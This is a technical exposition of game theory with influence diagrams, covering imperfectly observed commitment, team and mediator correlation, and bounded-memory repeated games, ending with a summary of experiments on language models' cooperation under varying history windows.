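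Now suppose the worker has to go to university and the firm does not know it. The firm keeps its earlier rule, which depends on the equilibrium. In one equilibrium nobody goes to university, so the firm's rule for graduates never applies and could be anything. When made to go, the average worker gets 3.5 if the firm hires graduates, −1.5 if it rejects them, and a payoff in between if it hires only some.

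When there are several agents, some may know of a change that others don't. Mishra and colleagues handle this by putting the changes in order. Each agent chooses its policy after the changes it can see and before those it cannot, and its policy then stays fixed.

Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each serve one year if they cooperate with each other and two years if both defect. If only one defects, he goes free and the other serves five. An official tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Bob still defects. Alice now believes that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, as well as mutual defection. Suppose she therefore cooperates half the time. The expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5, so the offer has made the prisoners worse off. It doesn't matter whether the offer was genuine, because they never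 both cooperate. The example requires Alice to be rather generous, since even with the offer, defecting is never worse for her than cooperating.

An intervention can also change the parameters of the utility nodes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who commit to both a rule and payments that depend on the outcome. In this game, the leader could commit to Up and promise the follower 1 if he plays Right. He would then be indifferent, and if he broke the tie in her favour, she would keep 4 − 1 = 3. But payments cannot raise her payoff above 3.5. If she plays Up with a probability p above 1/2, she must pay him 2p − 1 on average to keep him playing Right, which leaves her with 4 − p, less than 3.5.

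### A signal that is right nine times out of ten

In the fourth graph, the follower sees a signal, "up" or "down", instead of the leader's action. The signal matches the action with probability 0.9. It is a chance node with an edge from Lead and an edge to Follow, and the two decisions have no direct edge between them. The leader cannot commit to a rule.

When the follower sees the leader's action, the relevance graph has only one arrow, from his rule to hers. If he sees only the signal, however, the path from Π_Lead through Lead to his payoff is open, and he needs her rule to interpret the signal, as Alice needed Bob's rule to interpret a doctor's visit. The two rules then form a cycle, as in the first graph.

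Replacing or deleting an observation edge does not always create such a dependence. Mishra and colleagues note that deleting the edge from education to hiring in the hiring game removes one, because a firm that cannot see education has no reason to care who goes to university.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the first mover's advantage in pure equilibria, where neither player randomizes. Suppose the leader plays Down in such an equilibrium. The follower knows her rule, so he plays Right even when the signal is "up", which he takes to be an error. She could then get 4 by switching to Up, so this is not an equilibrium. If her rule is to play Up, he likewise ignores the signal and always plays Left, and she has no reason to change. The only pure equilibrium is therefore Up and always Left, which gives her 2, the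 same as if he had seen nothing.

The argument holds however small the chance of error, even one in a million, as long as either signal can follow either action. If the signal were perfect, the follower could not dismiss seeing Down as a mistake.

### The equilibrium with randomness

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure equilibria. The game also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise and the leader keeps most of her advantage. The following example uses a signal that is 90% accurate.

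The leader plays Down with probability 0.9 and Up with probability 0.1. The probability that she plays Up and the signal is "up" is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that she plays Down and the signal is wrongly "up" is also 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A follower who sees "up" therefore thinks both moves are equally likely and is indifferent between Left and Right. If he sees "down", he is almost sure that she played Down, so he plays Right.

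To keep the leader willing to randomise, the follower must make Up and Down equally good for her. He does this by playing Right with probability 0.375 after "up". If she plays Up, he then plays Right with probability 0.9 × 0.375 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4375. If she plays Down, he plays Right with probability 0.1 × 0.375 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9375. Her expected payoffs are

- from Up: 2 + 2 × 0.4375 = 2.875,
- from Down: 1 + 2 × 0.9375 = 2.875.

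The leader plays Up just often enough that the follower cannot dismiss an "up" signal as an error. He therefore responds to the signal, which gives her a reason to play Down most of the time.

There is a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays Up with probability 0.9. The follower plays Left after "up" and plays Right with probability 0.625 after "down". She gets only 2.125. The table shows how her payoffs in the three equilibria vary with the accuracy of the signal:

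| Accuracy | Pure equilibrium | Mostly Up | Mostly Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 2.01 | 2.99 |
| 90% | 2 | 2.125 | 2.875 |
| 80% | 2 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 70% | 2 | – | – |

Below 75%, the signal is too weak for any response to it to compensate the leader for the 1 she gives up by playing Down, so only the pure equilibrium remains. As the accuracy approaches 100%, the last column approaches 3. The other two approach 2, her payoff in the equilibrium with the non-credible threat when the follower sees her action perfectly. With a small amount of noise, the leader can therefore still get close to 3, but subgame perfection no longer rules out the outcome in which she gets 2, because always playing Left is a best reply to Up at both signals.

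Van Damme and Hurkens combine elements of two existing theories of how players settle on one of several equilibria, and the combination selects the equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game similar to one of Bagwell's that differed in the quality of the signal. The experiment found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

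Noise has the opposite effect on a leader who can commit to a rule. Suppose the follower knows her rule and also sees the 90% signal. If she commits to Up with probability 0.1, an "up" signal leaves him indifferent. If he breaks the tie in her favour, he plays Right whatever he sees, and she gets 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.1. In the best equilibrium without commitment she uses the same rule, but he must sometimes answer "up" with Left to keep her from playing Up more often. Her best commitment is worth 3 with a perfect signal and 3.5 with no signal, so she prefers a follower who sees her actions badly.

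### When looking costs something

A follower may also be able to see the action perfectly, but at a small cost. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games the leader's advantage then disappears, and payoffs are the same as if her action were unobservable. Their applications include standard models in which firms choose quantities or prices one after the other.

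To draw this, we give the follower another decision node, Look. The signal shows the leader's action if he looks and is blank if he doesn't. Look has edges to the signal, to Follow and to his payoff. Looking lowers his payoff by c, and in a pure equilibrium he already knows what the leader will do, so he doesn't look. She can then switch to Up without him noticing, and the only pure equilibrium again gives her 2.

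With this payoff table, however, randomising fully restores the leader's advantage if c is below 1/2. Suppose the follower looks half the time and plays Right when he does not look. If the leader plays Up, he plays Left if he looked and Right if he did not, so she gets 2 or 4, an average of 3. Down also gives her 3, because he plays Right either way. If she plays Up with probability c, he expects 1 − c whether he looks or not, so neither player can gain by changing policy. With c = 0.05, she needs to play Up only one time in twenty to make looking worthwhile for him.

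Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that an equilibrium with randomness also fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the second mover can pay for a more or less precise signal.

### What edges say about time

An observation edge fixes an order, because nobody can see a choice before it is made. A longer chain does too, so the path from Lead through the signal to Follow means that the leader acts first, even though the follower never sees her action directly.

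If no directed path connects two decisions, the graph does not specify their order. In the first graph, the players might choose at the same moment, or either one might have chosen the day before and sealed the choice in an envelope. All three cases have the same graph and the same equilibrium, with a payoff of 2 for the leader, so she gains nothing by acting early if the follower cannot observe her choice.

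A game tree has to put one decision above the other even when the players move simultaneously. The first graph can become a tree with the leader at the top and the follower's two nodes in one information set, or a tree with the follower at the top and the leader's two nodes in one information set. Hammond and colleagues therefore convert a MAID into a set of trees, one for each order that the edges allow. Any of these trees can be used to find the Nash equilibria, because the players have the same information and payoffs in all of them.

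When the leader commits to a rule, the edges from Rule place that choice before both Lead and Follow, but they do not order Lead and Follow relative to each other. The machine can toss its coin before the follower moves, at the same time or afterwards, so the leader can have the advantage of moving first even when her action comes last.

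## Randomness shared by teammates or supplied by a mediator

In most of the games so far, each agent has randomised independently, but several agents can also act on the same random draw. Teammates can use a shared draw to make up for what they cannot tell each other, and agents with different interests may accept one from an outside mediator.

### A team as one agent that forgets

Two guards protect a building with a north gate and a south gate. A thief picks one gate, and the guards catch him only if both of them are there. They get 1 if they catch him and 0 if they don't, and the thief loses whatever they gain. The graph has one decision node for each of the three (First, Second and Thief) and no observation edges, because they all choose without seeing what the others do.

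*Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (2005) represents such a team as a single rational individual with imperfect recall. Detwarasiti and Shachter assume the members have the same beliefs and preferences but usually cannot share all their information. The missing edge from First to Second then means the team has forgotten which gate it chose first. Tewolde and colleagues add the case of a widely distributed agent, which must act in one place before it learns what happened in another.

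A single agent's policy has to meet a higher standard than the choices of separate players, as with the robot and its two shelves. If both guards watch the north gate and the thief uses the south one, neither guard can help by moving alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium for three separate players. A single agent controlling both guards would move them both. Detwarasiti and Shachter use "stable" solutions, which combine optimality with the idea of equilibrium, and extend the concept from individual decisions to sets of decisions. Keeping both guards at the north gate is stable when each guard's decision is considered separately, but not when the two are considered together.

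### No link, a seed or a signal

If the guards randomise independently, they face forgetful Bob's problem with the payoffs rescaled. Their best strategy is for each to toss a fair coin, which catches the thief with probability 1/4 at either gate.

The guards could instead toss one coin before their shift and both go to the gate it indicates. This adds a correlation variable to the graph, with edges to First and Second but none to Thief. The guards now catch the thief half the time, whichever gate he picks.

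A signal during play is an edge, direct or through a message node, that carries something from one guard to the other after the game has begun. It can do more than the coin if a guard has learned something in the meantime. Suppose the first guard sees which gate the thief is heading for, which adds an edge from Thief to First. The table gives the probability of a catch that the guards can guarantee:

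| Link between the guards | First guard sees nothing | First guard sees the thief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Coin tossed before the shift | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Private radio message from first to second | 1/2 | 1 |

When the first guard can follow the thief, the shared coin adds nothing, because it carries no information about where the thief went. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) makes the same distinction between a correlation device, which gives recommendations before play, and a communication device, which gives them during play.

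If a team is merged into a single agent, a shared coin toss before play gives that agent a mixed policy. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* therefore defines the equilibrium of a team with a shared coin as a mixed Nash equilibrium of the game in which one player controls the whole team. Fox and colleagues find mixed policies more natural for teams than for individuals, since teammates can meet and agree on a random seed before play.

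### What a team can secure without a seed

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies a team that faces a single adversary and whose members cannot correlate their choices. A team-maxmin strategy gives each member independent probabilities, chosen to make the team's worst-case payoff as high as possible. The paper's main result is that the adversary always has a response that forms a Nash equilibrium with such a strategy. For the guards and the thief, this is the equilibrium in which all three toss fair coins. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to some games with infinitely many strategies.

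No Nash equilibrium gives the team more than the team-maxmin strategy guarantees. In any equilibrium, the adversary holds the team to the lowest payoff that the team's probabilities allow, and the team-maxmin strategy makes this minimum as high as possible. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that other equilibria may be much worse for the team. The equilibrium with both guards at the wrong gate gives them nothing.

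The merged agent would not keep to two separate coins, because, like forgetful Bob, it could gain by changing both rules at once.

Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, call the loss from having no shared randomness the defensive gap. For the two guards, this gap is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. If it took ten guards to catch the thief, they would still succeed half the time with a shared coin, but only once in 1,024 attempts with separate coins. Schulman and Vazirani's bound implies that if no payoff is negative, k team members with m actions each can always secure at least 1/m^(k−1) of what a shared seed would give them. The guards get exactly this minimum share.

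To secure it, members cannot keep the frequencies they would use with a shared seed. Suppose a catch is worth 1 at the north gate and 99 at the south gate. With a shared seed, the guards should both be at the north gate 99% of the time, which gives them an expected payoff of 0.99 whatever the thief does. If each guard still chooses north 99% of the time but randomises independently, they are both at the south gate only once in 10,000 nights on average. The thief then goes south, and the guards' expected payoff falls to 0.0099. They do best if each chooses north with probability of about 0.909, for an expected payoff of 0.826. Independent randomisation reduces the probability of rare joint actions proportionally more than that of common ones, so each member has to play its part in the rare ones more often.

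The exact probability in this example is √99/(1 + √99), which is irrational. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) notes that this can happen with only two teammates and three different payoffs, and reports that the team-maxmin value is hard even to approximate. An arbitrary Nash equilibrium of such a game is easier to find. Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, list finding one exactly as CLS-complete and cite an efficient approximation scheme. But a method that accepts any equilibrium may return one that places the guards at the wrong gate.

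More communication can raise the team's payoff and also make its problem easier to solve. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) describe the problem as very hard without communication, sometimes hard with communication only before play, and solvable in polynomial time with private communication during play. If teammates pass on everything they see and do, the merged agent has perfect recall. With only a seed, the team has to choose a distribution over joint plans, and there can be extremely many of them. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore trains teams to coordinate without working through the joint plans.

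### Recommendations from a mediator

Agents with different interests can also use a common draw, as in the correlated equilibrium that Robert Aumann described in 1974. A mediator draws a pure policy for each agent from a known joint distribution κ and recommends to each agent its own policy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by departing from its recommendation when the others follow theirs.

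Let r be a policy that the mediator might recommend to agent i, d any other pure policy of that agent, and o a combination of pure policies for the other agents. The condition, for every i, r and d, is

Σ_o κ(r, o) · EU_i(r, o) ≥ Σ_o κ(r, o) · EU_i(d, o).

Dividing both sides by the total probability of r turns the weights into the agent's beliefs about the other recommendations, given its own.

Fox and colleagues add the mediator to the graph as a correlation variable C. It is a chance node because no agent in the game chooses κ, whereas forgetful Bob chose the probabilities of his own correlation variable. If the recommendations are public, C has an edge to every decision. If they are private, C has an edge to a separate node for each agent, such as C_A for Alice. Each of these nodes contains only that agent's recommendation and has edges only to that agent's decisions.

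In the game with the guards and the thief, the guards do better when the mediator's recommendations are private. The mediator could send both guards to the same gate, chosen by a fair coin toss, and choose the thief's gate by a second toss. With private recommendations, this is a correlated equilibrium in which the guards catch the thief half the time. It would not be an equilibrium if the recommendations were public, because the thief would see where the guards were going and use the other gate. A public draw can at best select which Nash equilibrium the players play, so the guards' chance of catching the thief cannot exceed 1/4, their chance in the best Nash equilibrium.

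### A job application with a free signal

Fox and colleagues work through a version of Michael Spence's job market, in which an applicant's signal costs nothing. Alice is hard-working (X = 1) or lazy (X = 0) with equal probability, and she knows which. She sends one of two signals, say a blue or a green folder. Bob sees the folder but not her temperament, and he hires her (B = 1) or rejects her (B = 0). Their payoffs are

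U_A = (6 − 2X) · B and U_B = 6 + (10X − 6) · B.

| | Bob hires | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is hard-working | Alice 4, Bob 10 | Alice 0, Bob 6 |
| Alice is lazy | Alice 6, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 6 |

Bob should hire Alice only if the probability that she is hard-working is at least 0.6. Without further information, that probability is 0.5, so hiring her would give him an expected payoff of 5, compared with 6 for not hiring her. Alice wants the job whether or not she is hard-working.

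Alice and Bob each have four pure policies. Alice has four because she can choose either colour for each temperament. Each of a player's four policies has three alternatives, so there are 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 incentive constraints. Fox and colleagues solve them by algebra and find that every correlated equilibrium gives Alice 0 and Bob 6.

A shorter argument gives the same result. Alice's recommendation covers both temperaments, so it tells her the same about Bob's policy whether she is hard-working or lazy. In either case she picks the colour more likely to get her the job. Bob therefore hires her with the same probability h for both temperaments, and his expected payoff is

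6 + 0.5 × 4h − 0.5 × 6h = 6 − h.

He could ignore the mediator and always reject, which would give him 6, so h must be 0.

Fox and colleagues add that Alice must send the same signal whatever her temperament, though their constraints don't require this. The mediator could toss a coin to decide whether hard-working Alice uses blue and lazy Alice green, or the reverse. If Bob doesn't learn the result, he can't infer her temperament from the folder, so he still rejects everybody.

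### Recommendations that arrive one decision at a time

In 2008, Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed an alternative for game trees, in which a player learns each recommended move only when play reaches the point where it applies. Fox and colleagues adapt it to MAIDs as the MAID correlated equilibrium. The mediator still draws a full set of pure policies at the start. When play reaches a decision context, the mediator tells the agent only the recommended action for that context. An agent that disobeys gets no further recommendations. The distribution the mediator draws from is a MAID correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying.

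In the graph, C now points to one recommendation node for each decision. Each recommendation node also needs edges from whatever the agent observes at that decision, because the action to reveal depends on the context. In the job market, the edges run from Alice's temperament to C_A and from her folder to C_B.

With this change, Bob can sometimes hire. The mediator picks a code colour by a fair coin toss. It recommends the code colour to Alice if she is hard-working and a colour from a separate coin toss if she is lazy. It recommends that Bob hire her if her folder has the code colour and reject her otherwise. There are three possible results:

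| Alice | Folder | Probability | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard-working | code colour | 1/2 | 4 | 10 |
| lazy | code colour, by luck | 1/4 | 6 | 0 |
| lazy | other colour | 1/4 | 0 | 6 |

On average Alice gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and Bob gets 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so both do better than in any correlated equilibrium of the original kind.

Neither Alice nor Bob has a reason to disobey the mediator. Hard-working Alice is certain to get the job if she follows the recommendation. Lazy Alice has an even chance of getting it with either colour, because her recommendation is unrelated to the code. When the mediator tells Bob to hire, Alice is twice as likely to be hard-working as lazy, so hiring gives him 2/3 × 10 ≈ 6.67 on average, compared with 6 for rejecting her. When it tells him to reject, he knows that she is lazy, so rejecting her is better for him.

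The same draw would fail if Alice received her whole policy at once. If the policy were "blue if hard-working, green if lazy", lazy Alice would know that blue was the code and use it. Every applicant would then match the code, hiring would be worth only 5 to Bob, and he would stop hiring.

This is why delaying information enlarges the set of outcomes. An agent can base a deviation only on what it knows, and it knows less when it sees one action at a time than when it has the full plan. Any profitable deviation under staggered recommendations would also be available to an agent with the full plan, so every correlated equilibrium is also a MAID correlated equilibrium. The job market shows that some MAID correlated equilibria are not correlated equilibria, because lazy Alice can use the code only if she has the full plan. The threat to withhold later recommendations can enlarge the set further,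 but not here, because Alice and Bob each decide only once.

### When a computer can find one quickly

Staggering also shortens the list of incentive constraints. Suppose an agent makes 30 decisions, each with one binary observation and two actions. It has 4^30 pure policies, more than 10^18, but only 60 decision contexts. The ordinary definition compares each policy with every other. Fox and colleagues say that nobody knows whether an algorithm can find an ordinary correlated equilibrium of a MAID in polynomial time. They show that a linear program can find a MAID correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if the game has bounded treewidth and sufficient recall.

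Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To calculate it, we connect any two nodes that share a child and ignore the direction of the arrows. We then add as few shortcuts as we can until every loop of four or more nodes has one. The treewidth is one less than the number of nodes in the largest group whose members are all directly connected. In the job market without a mediator, the nodes for temperament, folder and hiring are all directly connected, because temperament and hiring share the utility nodes as children. No such group is larger, so the treewidth is 2.

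Bounded treewidth means this number stays below a fixed limit as the games get bigger. Standard methods for computing probabilities in a network take time exponential in the treewidth, so the limit keeps expected utilities easy to compute. The limit also restricts how many observations a decision can have, because a node and its parents form a connected group.

An agent has sufficient recall when there are no cycles of dependence among its own decision rules. This lets the algorithm put the decision contexts in a usable order. Wan Huang and von Stengel gave such an algorithm for game trees with perfect recall, and Fox and colleagues sketch a proof that sufficient recall, a weaker condition, is enough. The job market meets this condition because each agent decides once. The guards' game meets it when the three players are separate, but not when the guards are merged into one agent, because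 each guard's best rule then depends on another rule of the same agent.

### A mediator who knows Alice's temperament

The mediator has to know whether Alice is hard-working or lazy in order to give her the code if she is hard-working and a random colour if she is lazy. Fox and colleagues simply assume a trusted mediator, but the gains in the job market depend on this knowledge.

If the mediator had to ask Alice whether she is hard-working, lazy Alice would say yes. Bob would then have to hire lazy applicants at least as often as hard-working ones. His payoff is 6 + 2h − 3l, where h and l are the probabilities that he hires hard-working Alice and lazy Alice. If l is at least h, this is below 6 unless both are 0, so Bob never hires her and the outcome is again 0 for Alice and 6 for Bob.

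If the mediator misjudges an applicant's temperament with probability e in either direction, one whose folder matches the code is hard-working with probability (2 − e)/3. Bob is willing to hire if this probability is at least 0.6, so the scheme works even when the mediator is wrong up to one time in five.

The code works like a password, and with only two colours it is easy to guess. With ten colours, lazy Alice would match only one time in ten, and the payoffs would be 2.3 for Alice and 7.7 for Bob. As the number of colours grows, Bob's payoff approaches 8, which is what he would get with an observation edge from Alice's temperament to his own decision. The mediator thus provides part of what that edge would provide, and an employer who could find a mediator who knows Alice's temperament might prefer to ask about it directly.

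The mediator must also be honest. Knowing the code would raise lazy Alice's expected payoff from 3 to 6, so she would pay up to 3 for it. The graph excludes bribery by making C a chance node. If the real mediator is a recruitment agency that earns a fee for each hire, C should be a decision node with its own utility node, and the agency's choices would need incentive constraints too. The requirements on the guards' coin are much weaker, since it must stay hidden from the thief but doesn't have to depend on information about any player.

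## Repeated play with a limited window of past rounds

An agent in a repeated game has more to remember each round, but it may see only the recent past. A language model works from its context, the text it receives with each request. The context has a maximum length, so in a long interaction the program around the model often drops the oldest text. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) limits memory on purpose. A model plays 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each prompt contains the payoff table and only the last ten rounds. A MAID represents this limit by leaving out the edges from earlier rounds to the current decision.

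### Counting edges and contexts

Suppose Alice and Bob play the same game repeatedly. In round t, Alice chooses A_t and Bob simultaneously chooses B_t, each from two actions. Each player has a utility node for each round t, with edges from A_t and B_t.

If both players see the last k rounds in full, each decision has 2k observation edges. A round has four possible outcomes, so a decision has 4^k contexts. If a player sees only what the other did, there are k edges and 2^k contexts:

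| Rounds visible | Contexts, both actions visible | Contexts, only the other's actions visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

Each of the first k rounds has fewer contexts than later rounds, because there are fewer past rounds to observe. After that, the number per round stays the same however long the game lasts. With a full memory of both players' actions, round 30 alone would have 4^29 contexts, or about 2.9 × 10^17.

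A language model applies the same weights to every prompt. If it can't tell the round number from the prompt, it uses the same decision rule in every round with a full window, and is absent-minded, like the driver. Below, we assume that Alice and Bob know the round number unless we say otherwise.

### What one round of memory has to contain

Suppose first that both players see both actions of the previous round. No edge skips a round, so any path from a rule for an earlier round to a payoff in round 3 or later must leave round 2 through A_2 or B_2. In round 3, Alice knows both actions, so every such path is blocked and her earlier rules are irrelevant to her later ones. Her later rules are relevant to her earlier ones, but these arrows all run in one direction, so they form no cycle. She has sufficient recall, although from round 3 on she has forgotten part of the past.

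The players can solve this game by working backwards from the last round. Within a round their two rules may depend on each other, but each outcome of the previous round leads to a separate two-by-two game. A 30-round game splits into 1 + 29 × 4 = 117 of these small games, compared with about 3.8 × 10^17 with full memory.

This depends on payoffs adding up over the rounds. If a prize went to whoever had the higher total at the end, every action would have an edge to the prize node. Old rounds would then affect the prize directly, and Alice would need to know the current totals.

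Suppose each player sees only the other's last action. In round 2, Alice knows B_1 but not A_1, while Bob knows A_1 and may respond to it. The path Π_A1 → A_1 → B_2 → payoff is open, so Alice's first decision rule is relevant to her second. Her second rule is also relevant to her first, because what she gains by influencing Bob's second action depends on what she does in round 2. The two rules form a cycle, so sufficient recall fails after only two rounds.

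Whether this does harm depends on the payoffs. Suppose Bob copies Alice's last action, and the payoffs in round 2 are the same as in the example of the robot with two shelves. Apart from the first round's payoff, Alice then faces the same problem as the robot, because her second action should match her first, which she can't see.

Unequal windows can cause the same problem. If Alice sees only the last full round and Bob sees the last ten, Bob may respond in round 3 to what Alice did in round 1, which she no longer sees. Alice then lacks sufficient recall, but Bob has it, because he sees everything that she can respond to. Whether an agent has sufficient recall can therefore depend on how much the other agent remembers.

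### Three rounds against an opponent who copies

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose Bob plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Alice's previous action. Alice sees the previous round and knows that there are three rounds.

She starts from the last round. The table gives the total she can still earn from each action if she plays her best afterwards:

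| Round | Her previous action | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | defect | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | cooperate | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 2 | defect | 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1 | – | 3 + 8 = 11 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Alice should cooperate twice and then defect, for a total of 11. Always cooperating gives her 9, and always defecting gives her 7. None of the eight possible sequences of actions gives more than 11, so remembering round 1 in round 3 would not increase her total, but it would raise the number of contexts in that round from 4 to 16.

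The round number matters more here than the history. Suppose Alice uses one rule throughout and can recognise only the first round, by its empty history. If she cooperates in rounds 1 and 2, she sees mutual cooperation before both rounds 2 and 3, so she cannot plan to cooperate in round 2 and defect in round 3. If she starts by cooperating, her best rule is to cooperate with probability 1/2 after mutual cooperation, which earns 9.5 on average. She does better to defect, cooperate and then defect. One rule can produce this sequence because she sees a different history before each choice. It earns 5 + 0 + 5 = 10, which is 1 less than she could earn if she knew the round number.

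Bob's rule is fixed in the example. If Bob also chose his best rule and both players knew when the game would end, they would defect in the last round and therefore in every earlier one, even with a longer window. Each would score a total of 3.

### Memory and grudges

*Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) gives conditions under which forgetting leads to cooperation. It studies two-player games with common interests, in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than any other. In one example, the players get 2 each if they coordinate on one pair of actions, 1 each if they coordinate on another, and 0 otherwise. Getting 1 each is an equilibrium outcome, and it remains one when the game is repeated.

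The theorem adds the assumption that each player thinks the other is almost certainly rational but might be an automaton with a fixed strategy that depends only on the last few actions of its opponent. The possible automata must include, for each action, one that always takes it. If the probability of facing an automaton is small enough and the game is long enough, equilibria in pure strategies exist, and all of them give both players close to the best payoff.

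The proof shows why a bad equilibrium cannot last. One player could imitate an automaton that always takes the action leading to the best outcome. The other would experiment to find out which automaton it was facing and end up cooperating. Experimenting is safe because any offence soon drops out of an automaton's short memory.

This argument fails without the limit on memory, which applies only to the automata, while the rational players remember everything. In another example, the best outcome gives each player 3, but one automaton forever punishes anyone who tries the action needed to reach that outcome. If that automaton is likely enough among the irrational opponents, neither player tries the action, and both can remain at 2.

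The result fails for mixed equilibria. It also does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, which has no common interests because each player's favourite outcome is to defect alone. But Aumann and Sorin recall an earlier calculation by Aumann, Mordecai Kurz and Jonathan Cave for an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player sees only the other's last action. Each player has eight pure strategies, which specify a first action and a reply to each of the other's two actions. Repeatedly removing strategies that are never better than some other strategy, and sometimes worse, leaves both players with only tit-for-tat.

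Aumann and Sorin also explain why it matters whether players see their own past actions, which is the difference between the two windows above. Suppose Alice cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. After Bob defects once, she defects in the next round, and then in every later round because she sees her own previous defection. The edge from her own last action gives her sufficient recall, but it also lets her keep punishing Bob for a defection that is no longer in her window. She could not do this if she saw only Bob's last action.

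*Cooperation in Games with Forgetfulness* finds that forgetting can make cooperation harder by weakening the threat of punishment, but can also make severe punishments credible.

### A long memory against a short one

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) is best known for showing that one player can enforce an unfair share of the rewards. It also shows that if Alice's rule responds only to the last round, Bob can replace any policy that uses a longer memory with one that uses only the last round, without changing either player's average payoff.

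To find the short-memory policy, one counts how often Bob takes each action after each outcome. Suppose Alice plays tit-for-tat and Bob repeats a cycle of three cooperations and one defection. The outcomes then repeat in the order DC, CC, CC, CD, where C is cooperate, D is defect and Alice's action comes first. Bob has to remember more than one round, because he cooperates after the first CC and defects after the second. He does each equally often, so the short-memory policy has him toss a fair coin after every CC and cooperate after the other outcomes. In the long run, CC would still occur in half the rounds and DC and CD in a quarter each, so both players would still average 2.75 per round.

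The replacement works because Alice's next action depends only on the last outcome, so she cannot react to whether Bob counted or tossed a coin. The calculation uses the frequency of each action in each context, as did the conversion of a mixed policy into a behavioural one.

The result requires the same game, with the same actions and payoffs, to repeat indefinitely. Payoffs must be long-run averages, and Alice's rule must stay fixed. With a fixed number of rounds, Bob's replacement rule may have to change from round to round. The result does not cover how Bob finds out what Alice's rule is, and a longer memory may help him do that.

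Longer memory may also help against several opponents. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) finds evidence that strategies using only the last round perform worse in such settings because of their limited memory, and that optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform them. With three or more players, a difference in memory may also let players correlate their actions when they punish someone with limited recall. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (2019) shows that this correlation is at most proportional to the ratio of the punishers' recall to the punished player's.

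A cooperative player can have a short memory without being open to exploitation. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) characterises strategies that respond to the opponent's last n actions and sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, even if the opponent has a longer memory.

### Experiments with language models

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the window for seven open-weight models playing the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In each game, two or three copies of one model played together and saw everyone's actions in the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the game was very likely to continue, for example with 99% probability, and asked them to reason before choosing. They ran each setting three times.

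The paper describes the games as 500 rounds long, but also says that each game continued with probability 0.99 after every round, up to 500 rounds. If the experimenters applied that probability, the average game lasted about 99 rounds.

The effect of the window differed greatly between models and games. These are some of the cooperation rates, in per cent:

| Game and model | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
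|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma, Llama-4-Scout-17B | 35.2 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Trust game, Gemma-3-12B | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", meaning that cooperation decays as the window grows. They say that cooperation in the other ten stayed at 95% or more at every window length. In their table, this is true of only nine, and only for windows of two or more rounds. The tenth is presumably Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, which dipped to 90.2% with a ten-round window. Some of the 18 hardly changed. For example, Mistral-7B's cooperation rate in the trust game went from 37.8% with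 a two-round window to 34.8% with an 80-round window. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated at every window length from 1 to 80.

The low cooperation rates without any history fit the theory, since an agent that sees nothing cannot reward or punish. Cooperation was still possible at longer windows, so its decline there came from how the models responded to the additional history. An agent can ignore what it sees, so a window of 80 rounds permits every rule that a window of two permits. With the payoffs used above and a 99% chance of another round, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium at every window length from one upwards.

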